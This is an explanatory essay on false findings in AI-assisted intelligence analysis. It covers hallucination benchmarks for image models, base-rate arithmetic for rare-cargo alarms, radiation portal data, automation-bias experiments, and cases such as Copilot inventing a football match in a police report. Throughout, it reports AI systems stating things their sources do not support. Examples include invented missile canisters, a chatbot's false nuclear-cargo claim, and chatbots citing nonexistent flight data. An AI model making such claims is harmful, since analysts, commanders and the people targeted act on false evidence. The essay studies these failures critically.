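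Specialised training can greatly raise the scores. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to radar images of military vehicles and reports 98 per cent accuracy in identifying detailed features of the targets, which can take a human analyst years to master. The images come from MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s in which each small picture is centred on one vehicle in open country. The model didn't have to find the vehicle among cranes and containers, or recognise when an object was not a military vehicle. The Air Force's program also did well until its images changed, so the 98 per cent result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a busy port.

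These tests mostly score the final answer, which can hide errors in the explanation. A model's answer might correctly give the number of lorries outside a warehouse as four, while its explanation describes missile canisters on two of them that don't exist. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) introduced a test for this problem, with 371 image-question pairs that involve counting, locating objects and inferring their features. The test checks the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and counts any statement that the image doesn't support as a hallucination. The reference answers are used only to find contradictions, so a model gets no credit for reaching the right answer by relying on an invented object.

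Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, give examples of four such errors:

- The model described a swing with a triangular roof and a hanging seat where the image showed no such thing.
- It overlooked vehicles that were entering a car park.
- It gave the wrong colour for the surface of a basketball court.
- It misjudged where one vehicle was in relation to its surroundings.

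All four errors could occur in descriptions of a port scene. A model that invents a canister or puts a truck in the wrong place could make an ordinary delivery look suspicious, and one that overlooks a forklift could leave out the evidence that the delivery was ordinary. None of these tests appears to measure how often models invent weapons or misidentify cargo in pictures of ships, so there is no sound way to estimate an error rate for that task.

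A detector can also report an object that isn't there, but the error is easier to check. The detector draws a box at a particular place in the image and gives it a score and one label from a known list. A reviewer can look inside the box and see a turbine tower, and testers can count such mistakes over thousands of images. A written description such as "Several missile canisters are visible near the warehouse" gives the reviewer no exact place to look. It usually comes without a score, and an analyst can paste it straight into an intelligence report.

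Asking the model to mark each object it mentions may not solve this. In some of the radar tests that *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* covers, models recognised objects well but did badly when they had to locate an object described in text. A misplaced mark could send the reviewer to an empty patch of quay even though the object exists, or to a real container unrelated to the claim.

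## Why most alarms about rare cargo are false

Shipments of weapons parts are so rare that nearly all of a tool's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless shipment in a hundred. This applies whether the tool reads manifests or photographs.

### From an error rate to a probability

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 shipments carry weapons parts, and that a tool flags 95 per cent of those 10 and 1 per cent of the other 99,990. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.94 per cent of its roughly 1,010 alarms are right.

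An analyst looking at an alarm needs to know the tool's precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Many people would guess that this is 95 or 99 per cent, but the 95 per cent is the tool's recall, the share of weapons-related cargo that it flags. Bayes' rule converts recall into precision.

Write W for "carries weapons parts" and F for "flagged", and read P(F|W) as the probability that the tool flags a shipment, given that it carries weapons parts. There are two ways to calculate the share of all shipments that both carry weapons parts and get flagged:

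P(W) × P(F|W) = P(F) × P(W|F)

Dividing both sides by P(F) gives the rule:

P(W|F) = P(W) × P(F|W) ÷ P(F)

The chance that a flagged shipment carries weapons parts is the share of all shipments that are true alarms divided by the share that are flagged. True alarms make up 0.0001 × 0.95, or 0.000095, of all shipments, and false alarms make up 0.9999 × 0.01, or 0.009999. Dividing 0.000095 by the total of 0.010094 gives 0.0094, or 0.94 per cent.

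The rule is quicker to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a shipment carries weapons parts are 1 to 9,999. The tool flags 95% of weapons shipments and 1% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01), to about 1 to 105. Statisticians call that multiplier the likelihood ratio.

An answer with a likelihood ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, however confident it sounds. If a chatbot says yes to "Could this be for a nuclear programme?" for 95 per cent of the shipments that are meant for one and 95 per cent of those that aren't, its answer doesn't change the odds that a shipment is meant for one.

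### What a second check adds

Now suppose that analysts run a second check on everything the tool flags, and that it is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones. A third check does the same again:

| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Weapons shipments flagged, out of 10 | Harmless shipments flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
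|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Three | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

A check that makes the same errors as the tool leaves the share of correct alarms at 0.9 per cent, however often it is repeated. Asking the same chatbot about the same manifest twice is almost this kind of check, because the manifest leaves out the same facts both times.

Most checks are only partly independent, and even a small overlap in their errors makes a second check much less effective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 false alarms come from an ambiguous trade name that misleads every tool. The second check then keeps those 100, plus 9 of the other 900. Only 7.6 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct, compared with 47 per cent if the checks were fully independent. A third tool with the same weakness raises the figure to just 7.9 per cent. To improve on this, analysts need a check that doesn't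 depend on the trade name, such as the manufacturer's data sheet.

### When intelligence has narrowed the search

Analysts don't usually pick ships at random. If a reliable informant has named a port and a shipping company, the base rate among the remaining shipments may be much higher than one in 10,000, and the same tool becomes much more useful:

| Shipments that carry weapons parts | Share of the tool's alarms that are right |
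|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

An alarm about rare cargo is more likely to be true if there were already good reasons to suspect the ship. The US military may have had such reasons to look at the Chinese ship in spring 2026 before anyone asked a chatbot about it, but the published accounts don't describe them. The chatbot's error rates haven't been published either, so Bayes' rule can't be used to calculate how likely its claim was to be true.

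The improvement in the table depends on two conditions that often aren't met. One is that the tool hasn't already used the tip that narrowed the search. If the informant's report is in the folder a chatbot reads, the analyst may be counting one source twice.

The other condition is that the tool still wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless shipments. It may flag more of them in a group that analysts selected because it looked suspicious, since the harmless shipments in that group look suspicious too. If 10 of 100 shipments carry weapons parts and the tool flags 30 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises an average of 9.5 true alarms and 27 false ones. Only 26 per cent of its alarms are then right, compared with 91 per cent if it flags 1 per cent of the harmless shipments.

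### Missile ingredients from China to Iran

A claim about weapons cargo on a ship near Iran would have seemed believable in spring 2026, because reports of such cargo from China had been accumulating for more than a year. Most of the sea shipments were of sodium perchlorate, which manufacturers convert into ammonium perchlorate, the main oxidiser in solid rocket fuel.

*Suspected Chemical Shipments From China to Iran Raise Concerns* (Morgan, 2026) reports that two ships of IRISL, Iran's state shipping line, delivered about 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate in early 2025. European intelligence sources thought this was enough for 200 to 260 ballistic missiles. Another 2,000 tonnes followed in September and October. In April 2025, the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies over the trade. That same month, an explosion at the port of Bandar Abbas killed at least 70 people. Its reddish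 smoke and an account from inside Iran's security establishment both pointed to sodium perchlorate.

In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the month before and seized cargo bound from China to Iran. Unnamed officials described the cargo as dual-use components for conventional weapons.

The evidence about the 2026 voyages is weaker. Between February and early April, at least five Iranian-operated ships sailed for Iran from Gaolan, a port in southern China with large chemical stores. Experts inferred the cargo of two of them, the Shabdis and the Barzin, from the port, the owner and earlier voyages, according to Antena 3's *Suspiciuni că China se implică în războiul Iranului cu SUA*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post analysis. Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the most credible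 explanation was that the ships were loading what they had carried for the past year.

That is sound reasoning from a base rate, but it isn't an observation of the cargo. If analysts later record these voyages as known perchlorate shipments, the next ship from Gaolan will look more suspicious, even though nobody will have learned anything about what the earlier ships carried.

The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on Iranian customs data, that about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use parts reached Iran's Defense Ministry in the first half of 2026. Customs data that lists the ministry as the recipient is better evidence of military use than a ship's route.

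None of this cargo is nuclear. Sodium perchlorate has no role in a gas centrifuge, and the air shipments contained electronics for drones and missile guidance. The export controls also differ. Soha's Vietnamese article *Hai tàu Iran rời Trung Quốc chở nguyên liệu tên lửa* notes that sodium perchlorate, unlike ammonium perchlorate, is not even on the list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that coordinates missile export controls.

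In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 ships bound for Iran carry missile ingredients, one carries nuclear parts and 949 carry neither. A tool flags 95 per cent of each kind of weapons-related cargo and 1 per cent of the rest, producing about 58 alarms. If the analyst reports every alarm as "weapons-related cargo", 84 per cent of the reports are right, but if the analyst reports every alarm as "nuclear components", fewer than 2 per cent of them are right.

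A network that buys for a missile programme may also buy for a nuclear one, so the missile shipments make a nuclear claim more likely to be true, but only slightly. The 2026 ships from Gaolan were also Iranian-operated, so their record is weaker evidence about a Chinese ship.

Chatbots can also spread a false story that fits a familiar pattern. In June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran, a false claim circulated that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* found that several chatbots repeated or failed to debunk it. Meta's chatbot cited "flight data from tracking websites" as support.

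### Radiation alarms at ports

Ports and border crossings have produced real data on searches for very rare cargo. Radiation portal monitors are panels on either side of a traffic lane that measure the radiation from passing vehicles and containers and sound an alarm when it exceeds a set threshold. The same arithmetic applies to their alarms, even though they don't use language models.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scanned more than 1.2 billion vehicles and other conveyances between 2002 and May 2016. The scans set off more than 3.9 million alarms, or about one for every 300 scans (Owen, 2016, *An Examination of the Maritime Nuclear Smuggling Threat*). Owen, a senior CBP official, told Congress that officers had "successfully adjudicated" all of the alarms, but did not say how many turned out to be threats.

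No public source seems to say how many of the alarms were real, but it must be a tiny share. If even 1 per cent had been real, US Customs and Border Protection would have found 39,000 cases of nuclear or radiological smuggling in 14 years. Governments have reported only a few thousand incidents of all kinds to the International Atomic Energy Agency's trafficking database since 1993.

Worldwide, more than 10,000 radiation monitors raise hundreds of thousands of alarms a year, and natural radioactivity causes over 99 per cent of them, according to the IAEA's *Improved Assessment of Initial Alarms from Radiation Detection Instruments*. Some of the rest are caused by medical patients, whose treatment can leave them radioactive for days.

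The busiest sources of alarms are ordinary bulk goods. ORNL's *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2018 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2019), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, covers 837 monitors whose data other countries shared with the United States:

| Site | Alarms per 100,000 scans | Main innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Seaports | 1,660 | Ceramic tile, some fertilisers, abrasives |
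| Vehicle crossings | 330 | Naturally radioactive goods |
| Airports | 40 | Medical patients, nearby X-ray machines |

The seaport figure is somewhat higher than the 1,010 alarms in the invented example, so the example did not exaggerate the false alarm rate. Real nuclear smuggling is presumably much rarer than one shipment in 10,000, which would make the share of true alarms even lower.

These alarms are more accurate than a chatbot's false claim in one respect, because a load of tile really is radioactive and the monitor measures that correctly. It would be a mistake to conclude that the tile is a bomb, much as it would be for an analyst to conclude that "frequency converters" on a manifest are for centrifuges.

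Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that a patient who has just had radioactive treatment can give off far more gamma radiation than some nuclear threats do, so a stronger signal doesn't help to distinguish nuclear material from harmless sources. Raising the alarm threshold would therefore remove many weak alarms without making the remaining ones much more likely to come from nuclear material, and it could cause detectors to miss a real threat.

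### Missed shipments and false alarms

False alarms take up officers' time even when they are resolved correctly. When better alarm settings reduced the number of innocent alarms at American ports, CBP moved more than 88 officers to other work, a change worth over $10 million a year, according to CBRNE Central. Long runs of innocent alarms may also make operators careless. At one site, ORNL found that operators attributed alarms to natural radioactivity more often than expected, including for goods that shouldn't contain any. They could have dismissed a real threat among those goods as innocent.

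A missed shipment could contain an improvised nuclear device, which GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), a report by the congressional watchdog, says could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Misses are also harder to count than false alarms, because a miss triggers no alarm. DHS OIG's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022) found that the American monitors couldn't alert operators to a malfunction, and that some ports' procedures left out the required operational checks.

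Analysts can combine the same two checks to reduce either missed weapons or false alarms. If both must raise an alarm, two independent checks from the invented case flag 9.0 of the 10 weapons shipments and 10 harmless ones. If either alarm is enough, they flag 9.98 of the 10 weapons shipments and about 1,990 harmless ones.

A better instrument can reduce both missed detections and false alarms, but it is hard to build. The Department of Homeland Security tried to develop one, the advanced spectroscopic portal, which was meant to identify the source of radiation as well as detect it. To justify full production, the portal had to match existing monitors at detecting unmasked nuclear material while sending at least 80 per cent fewer harmless, naturally radioactive loads for further inspection. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013), it raised too many alarms over materials like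 kitty litter and granite in field tests, and sometimes wouldn't switch on. The department cancelled the programme, which it had expected to cost $2 billion to $3 billion. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reported that later replacement monitors also gave more alarms from harmless sources in tests than planned.

### Acting on a low probability

If the harm is great enough, it can make sense to act on an alarm that is probably false. People buy fire insurance for houses that almost certainly won't burn down. The journalist Ron Suskind describes an extreme version of this reasoning in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). By his account, Vice-President Dick Cheney argued after the September 2001 attacks that a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty.

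The argument is right that the probability alone doesn't settle what to do. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is true, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if it is true, and *C* the cost of acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If the loss is ten times the cost, *C*, acting is the better choice at any probability above about 9 per cent. But this comparison also depends on a realistic estimate of *C*. Boarding another country's ship on a false claim could start a fight with that country, so acting and not acting may both carry a small chance of disaster. The loss from a missed shipment of parts is also smaller than the loss from a bomb, because a weapons programme needs many other things and may buy the same parts elsewhere.

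There is usually a cheaper response than boarding, which is to look again. Suppose that looking again costs 1 unit, a wrongful boarding costs 1,000 and stopping a weapons shipment prevents 10,000 units of harm. These are invented values, applied to the 1,010 alarms:

| Response | Harm prevented | Cost of wrongful boardings | Cost of looking again | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board every flagged ship | 95,000 | 999,900 | 0 | −904,900 |
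| Run an independent check, then board only if it agrees | 90,250 | 9,999 | 1,009 | +79,242 |

Checking first lets about half a weapons shipment through, on average, and avoids some 990 wrongful boardings.

About one in 2,000 of the ships that the second check clears carries weapons parts. If stopping a shipment were worth more than roughly 2,000 wrongful boardings, the formula would justify boarding those ships too. Even then, if there is time, a third check or a few days of surveillance would probably be a better use of resources than boarding a thousand ships.

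Officials often have time to check an alarm while a ship is at sea. When The Washington Post published its analysis, the Barzin was off Malaysia, about 6,000 kilometres and a week from Iran. Officials may have had less time with the Chinese ship, which was already in the Middle East, but reading a manifest entry takes much less than a week.

American ports already separate the two responses. After an alarm, the truck goes through a second portal monitor, and then an officer scans it with a handheld detector that can identify the radioactive material. The second portal can rule out a passing glitch, but it is the same kind of instrument, so a load of granite will set it off again. The handheld detector adds more because it measures something different. It can still be wrong, and a smuggler could hide nuclear material inside a load of tile, so officers send its readings to specialists for analysis.

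## How a false finding passes reviewers and circulates as intelligence

Boarding the wrong ship is far worse than rechecking an alarm, but people rarely recheck a claim they have no reason to doubt. A chatbot's answer tends to get harder to doubt as it moves through an organisation, because someone puts it into a standard format, a busy reviewer approves it, and other people repeat it without seeing the source documents.

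### What the standard format leaves out

A finished report is unlikely to include any of the clues in a chat window that help a reader judge how far to trust an answer. The chat shows the analyst's question, including any leading words, and often the documents the analyst supplied. It may also show that the chatbot gave a different answer a minute earlier or couldn't find the buyer's name.

Even an accurate list of sources can mislead. Suppose a chatbot searches intercepts and trade records, and the analyst writes, "According to signals intelligence and commercial data, the vessel is carrying centrifuge components." A reader would assume that somebody on an intercept had mentioned centrifuges, even if the only relevant intercept concerned the ship's arrival time and the claim about centrifuges came from the chatbot alone.

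The format also adds signs of authority, such as a serial number, the name of a command and a classification marking. An American "secret" marking means that disclosing the information could seriously damage national security, not that the information is true. The marking can also make a claim harder to check, because the specialist who knows most about centrifuges may not have permission to read the intercepts.

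The Maritime Executive describes the report on the Chinese ship as "formatted like any other" and says commanders treated it as accurate. Their trust was understandable, because when people did all the drafting, a report in the standard format was decent evidence that somebody had spent time with the sources. A language model can produce the same layout and tone in seconds, whether or not anyone has read the sources. It also removes the contradictions and misused terms that might once have led a supervisor to ask what the writer had read.

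From then on, anyone who repeats the claim can cite the report. A staff officer who follows the citation finds a numbered document from a known command and will probably check no further.

### Pressure to produce more

According to Ynetnews, several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, which makes mistakes more likely. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. Știrile ProTV adds that some of the critics broadly support the military's use of AI.

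Faster drafting would do less harm if reviewing sped up too. Suppose a supervisor has six hours a day for reviews, and a team that used to submit four drafts a day now submits twelve, cutting the time for each from 90 minutes to 30. The supervisor can still correct the wording, but may have to stop opening the original documents.

Reviewers may also be unsure what to look for. CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite findings that AI helped produce, according to The Cipher Brief.

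CNN's sources also said that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning. This is plausible, but it is only their impression. If younger analysts use chatbots more often, they will make more chatbot errors even when they check each answer as carefully as their older colleagues.

### Following a robot's random advice

In experiments on automation bias, people usually make a judgement, see a machine's opinion and then have a chance to change their minds. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used this design with a robot whose advice was worthless.

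Participants imagined that they were directing an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

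| | Laboratory experiment, 135 people | Online experiment, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

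After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than chance, even though the robot had warned them at the start that it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues didn't test a robot without this warning, so it may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough.

The robot's appearance and speech made little difference to how often people changed their answers. Online, participants who met a talking humanoid did so in 67.9 per cent of disagreements, compared with 68.9 per cent for those who met a talking machine with a camera and 65.1 per cent for those who met a silent machine that gave its opinion in a text box. A chatbot that only produces text may therefore be almost as persuasive as one with a face and a voice.

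When the robot agreed with participants and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The robot agreed at random, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An analyst who already suspects a ship could become more certain in the same way when a chatbot says "yes".

"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for what these participants did. They were unsure of their answers and couldn't look at the marked pictures again. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should switch if the adviser is right more often than that, and these participants couldn't find out how accurate the robot was. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. They still used some judgement, since they were more likely to switch if their first answer had been wrong. So the experiments mainly show how much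 people trust an untested machine when they can't check it.

Analysts can usually reread the manifest if they have it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant training.

They also suggest making people deliberate before they see AI advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier study of meal planning. But in their own study, participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still deferred to it. Answering first may help more if people can recheck the evidence when the machine disagrees.

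### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a survey experiment on 9,000 adults, using a task that participants could often check for themselves. The participants came from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and cities in China and Russia, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who later repeated the experiment at the US military academy at West Point.

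Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In five easier rounds, they could still work out the answer from the picture. After most answers, they received a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was correct.

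Most people who did well in practice changed their answers less often. The best performers changed about 20 per cent of their answers when the AI was supposedly well tested and 16 per cent when it wasn't. The worst performers changed theirs at much the same rate either way. This suggests that a reviewer who understands export controls is better protected against a chatbot's mistakes than one who has to rely on the chatbot to explain what a frequency converter is.

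In their survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance on AI didn't fall steadily as people knew more about it. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. A short introductory course might therefore give analysts more confidence in a tool without making them better at spotting its errors, although the survey didn't test any courses.

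### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the original sample aged 25 or under who had been to university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, they counted how often people abandoned a correct answer because the AI was wrong.

The cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of those rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

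Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they can't show it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 per cent, which is little better than guessing. The model adjusts for this, but perhaps not completely. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many of them had probably already seen a chatbot get something wrong. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to take part.

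The results give some reason to doubt that young people in the military are generally credulous about AI. More of the cadets, who were about 23 on average, disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points. Civilians of the same age agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. But the cadets weren't compared with older analysts, so the results don't contradict the veterans who think younger analysts are less careful than older ones.

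Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgement, and in ordinary life it would be, but in the experiment the "well-tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The same sensible habit could lead reviewers to accept a false intelligence report labelled high confidence.

### What these experiments can show about analysts

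Tests on the public are good at showing what changes people's behaviour, because researchers can recruit thousands of participants and assign advice at random. But they can't establish an error rate for trained analysts, who have subject knowledge, colleagues to consult and more than ten seconds to decide. None of these three studies tested serving intelligence analysts or advice presented as chatbot prose.

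Training could make analysts more careful, but experience with a tool could make them less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a chatbot has summarised 200 manifests correctly, an analyst may reasonably check the next summary less carefully, even though it could contain an error.

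Asking people whether they trust AI may not reveal how they use it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that many participants doubted the robot's moral authority in their written explanations and that none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice or admit that a machine has swayed them. One participant called the system "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". That participant might have accepted a chatbot's claim about cargo, because it looks like "intel", while rejecting the same machine's opinion on whether to board the ship.

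### Rejecting correct advice

People also make mistakes by ignoring correct output from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

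*Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people will accept an AI's wrong advice if they currently trust it too much, and reject its correct advice if they trust it too little. If so, a scandal about a false report may not improve anyone's judgement. Analysts who relied on a chatbot too heavily before the Chinese ship episode might afterwards have dismissed a correct warning about another ship.

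It is difficult to measure how often false findings get past reviewers. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people are much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets against bad advice doesn't make them more likely to accept good advice.

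Those figures are probably far too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and about 44 per cent of rounds had an AI adviser. That makes about 519, almost the same as the 516 rounds on which the paper bases its percentages, so the 516 apparently include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept that answer would be counted as having "rejected" correct advice.

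Some people do reject good advice. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, participants kept their own answer in about 42 per cent of disagreements with the robot, which would sometimes have been right. But the West Point figures don't show that rejecting good advice is the more common mistake.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, included a fictitious football match in an assessment for local safety officials. The best account is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary. Cooke stressed that his findings were preliminary.

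The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October, a safety advisory group for public events, briefed by police, recommended that Maccabi's fans get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

The police report of 24 October stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place. West Ham played Olympiacos that night, in a different competition. Checking West Ham's past results would have exposed the error.

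The force had specialist staff who could have made that check. But Cooke found that some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The commander in charge of tactics wrote it, apparently with approval from the top of the force. Senior officers endorsed it, but nobody had properly validated it.

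Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was the source of the fictitious match, but Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report and doesn't attribute them to AI. Several exaggerated the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before:

| Police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty | The Dutch police said 1,200, and that the 5,000 had been in Paris for an Israeli national team match |
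| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinian demonstrators |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one alleged assault on one driver |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessments. Most of the problem would therefore have remained even if a ban on Copilot had kept the fictitious match out.

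A police officer also discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders in an important online meeting that nobody recorded. He took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said, because the surviving documents and people's memories disagreed. A misunderstanding can go unnoticed in an email summary as easily as in a chatbot's.

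Some of the errors in the written report had already circulated in a commander's letter of 10 October. One officer told the inspectors that the force had then based its main messages to the media on the report.

The advisory group made its recommendation on the ban eight days before it received the report containing the fictitious match, and the police briefing that day hadn't mentioned the match. Press coverage can still give the impression that the match caused the ban. The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*, for example, describes the document as one the force used to justify the ban, which is true of the attempt to defend the decision. Cooke believes that the report's inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds by the time of the recommendation. He doesn't establish when anyone searched with Copilot, so it isn't clear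 whether this applies to the match.

Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the claim about West Ham was "completely wrong" and came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he blamed a Google search and denied that the force had used AI, as Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports. He did not name Copilot until a letter of 14 January, 82 days after the police report.

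According to Firstpost, Guildford said that he had learned of Copilot's role only the previous Friday and had honestly believed his earlier explanation. But someone else in the force told Cooke's inspectors "in clear terms" that the match was an AI hallucination from a Copilot search. If the report had noted where the claim came from, Guildford would not have given two wrong explanations. The Jewish Chronicle reports that an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI only weeks before the error.

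### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, cancelled a false alarm about a gun, but armed police still confronted a 16-year-old student. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for firearms. On 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about the student, who was sitting outside Kenwood High School and had been holding a bag of crisps.

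Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station because it is after hours |
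| 7.23 pm | The first police officer arrives |

The review took about two minutes, and its conclusion was correct. But the software had already sent the alert to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Under the school system's procedures, most staff who receive an alert get it only for information, and the central safety office decides whether to call the police.

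The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which the inspector general found was easy to overlook while zooming in on the student's hand on a phone. The principal tried to reach the safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

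The alert also lost its context before it reached police. The software had flagged an image for human review, and the reviewers had rejected it, but the first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who heard that would reasonably expect a gun and wouldn't think to ask what a camera program had detected. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the student said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him.

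Accounts differ on what misled the software. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, and found no sign of racial bias. The student's grandfather still believes race played a part, and has asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. An assessment of the software alone can't answer that question, because it concerns the principal's judgement.

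The principal could have worked out that the alert was probably false, because staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. But it is hard to dismiss a picture of a possible gun at one's own school because of a percentage. The school system told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the software on, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

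The inspector general recommended twice-yearly training and a review of how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. An app could, in principle, mark an alert as cancelled wherever someone opens it, whereas a text message doesn't change after it is sent.

Intelligence services face a similar problem when they withdraw a report. They can correct the version in a shared database and notify the people who received it. But a commander's briefing slide that quotes the report will still quote the original, and the officer who made the slide may not remember who received copies of it.

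## How analysts check a claim against its sources

A false report is easiest to stop before anyone sends it, while the analyst still has the source documents open. The analyst has to trace each claim in the draft to its source record and check whether the record supports it.

### Eight steps

A full check of a finding about cargo goes in this order:

1. Split the draft into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
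2. Find the original record behind each claim, such as the bill of lading or the recording of a call.
3. Compare the wording of the claim with the wording of the record.
4. Confirm that the record concerns this ship and this voyage.
5. Ask whether any second source is independent of the first.
6. List innocent explanations for the same facts.
7. State how likely the conclusion is and how good the evidence for it is.
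8. Have someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer repeat the step that matters most.

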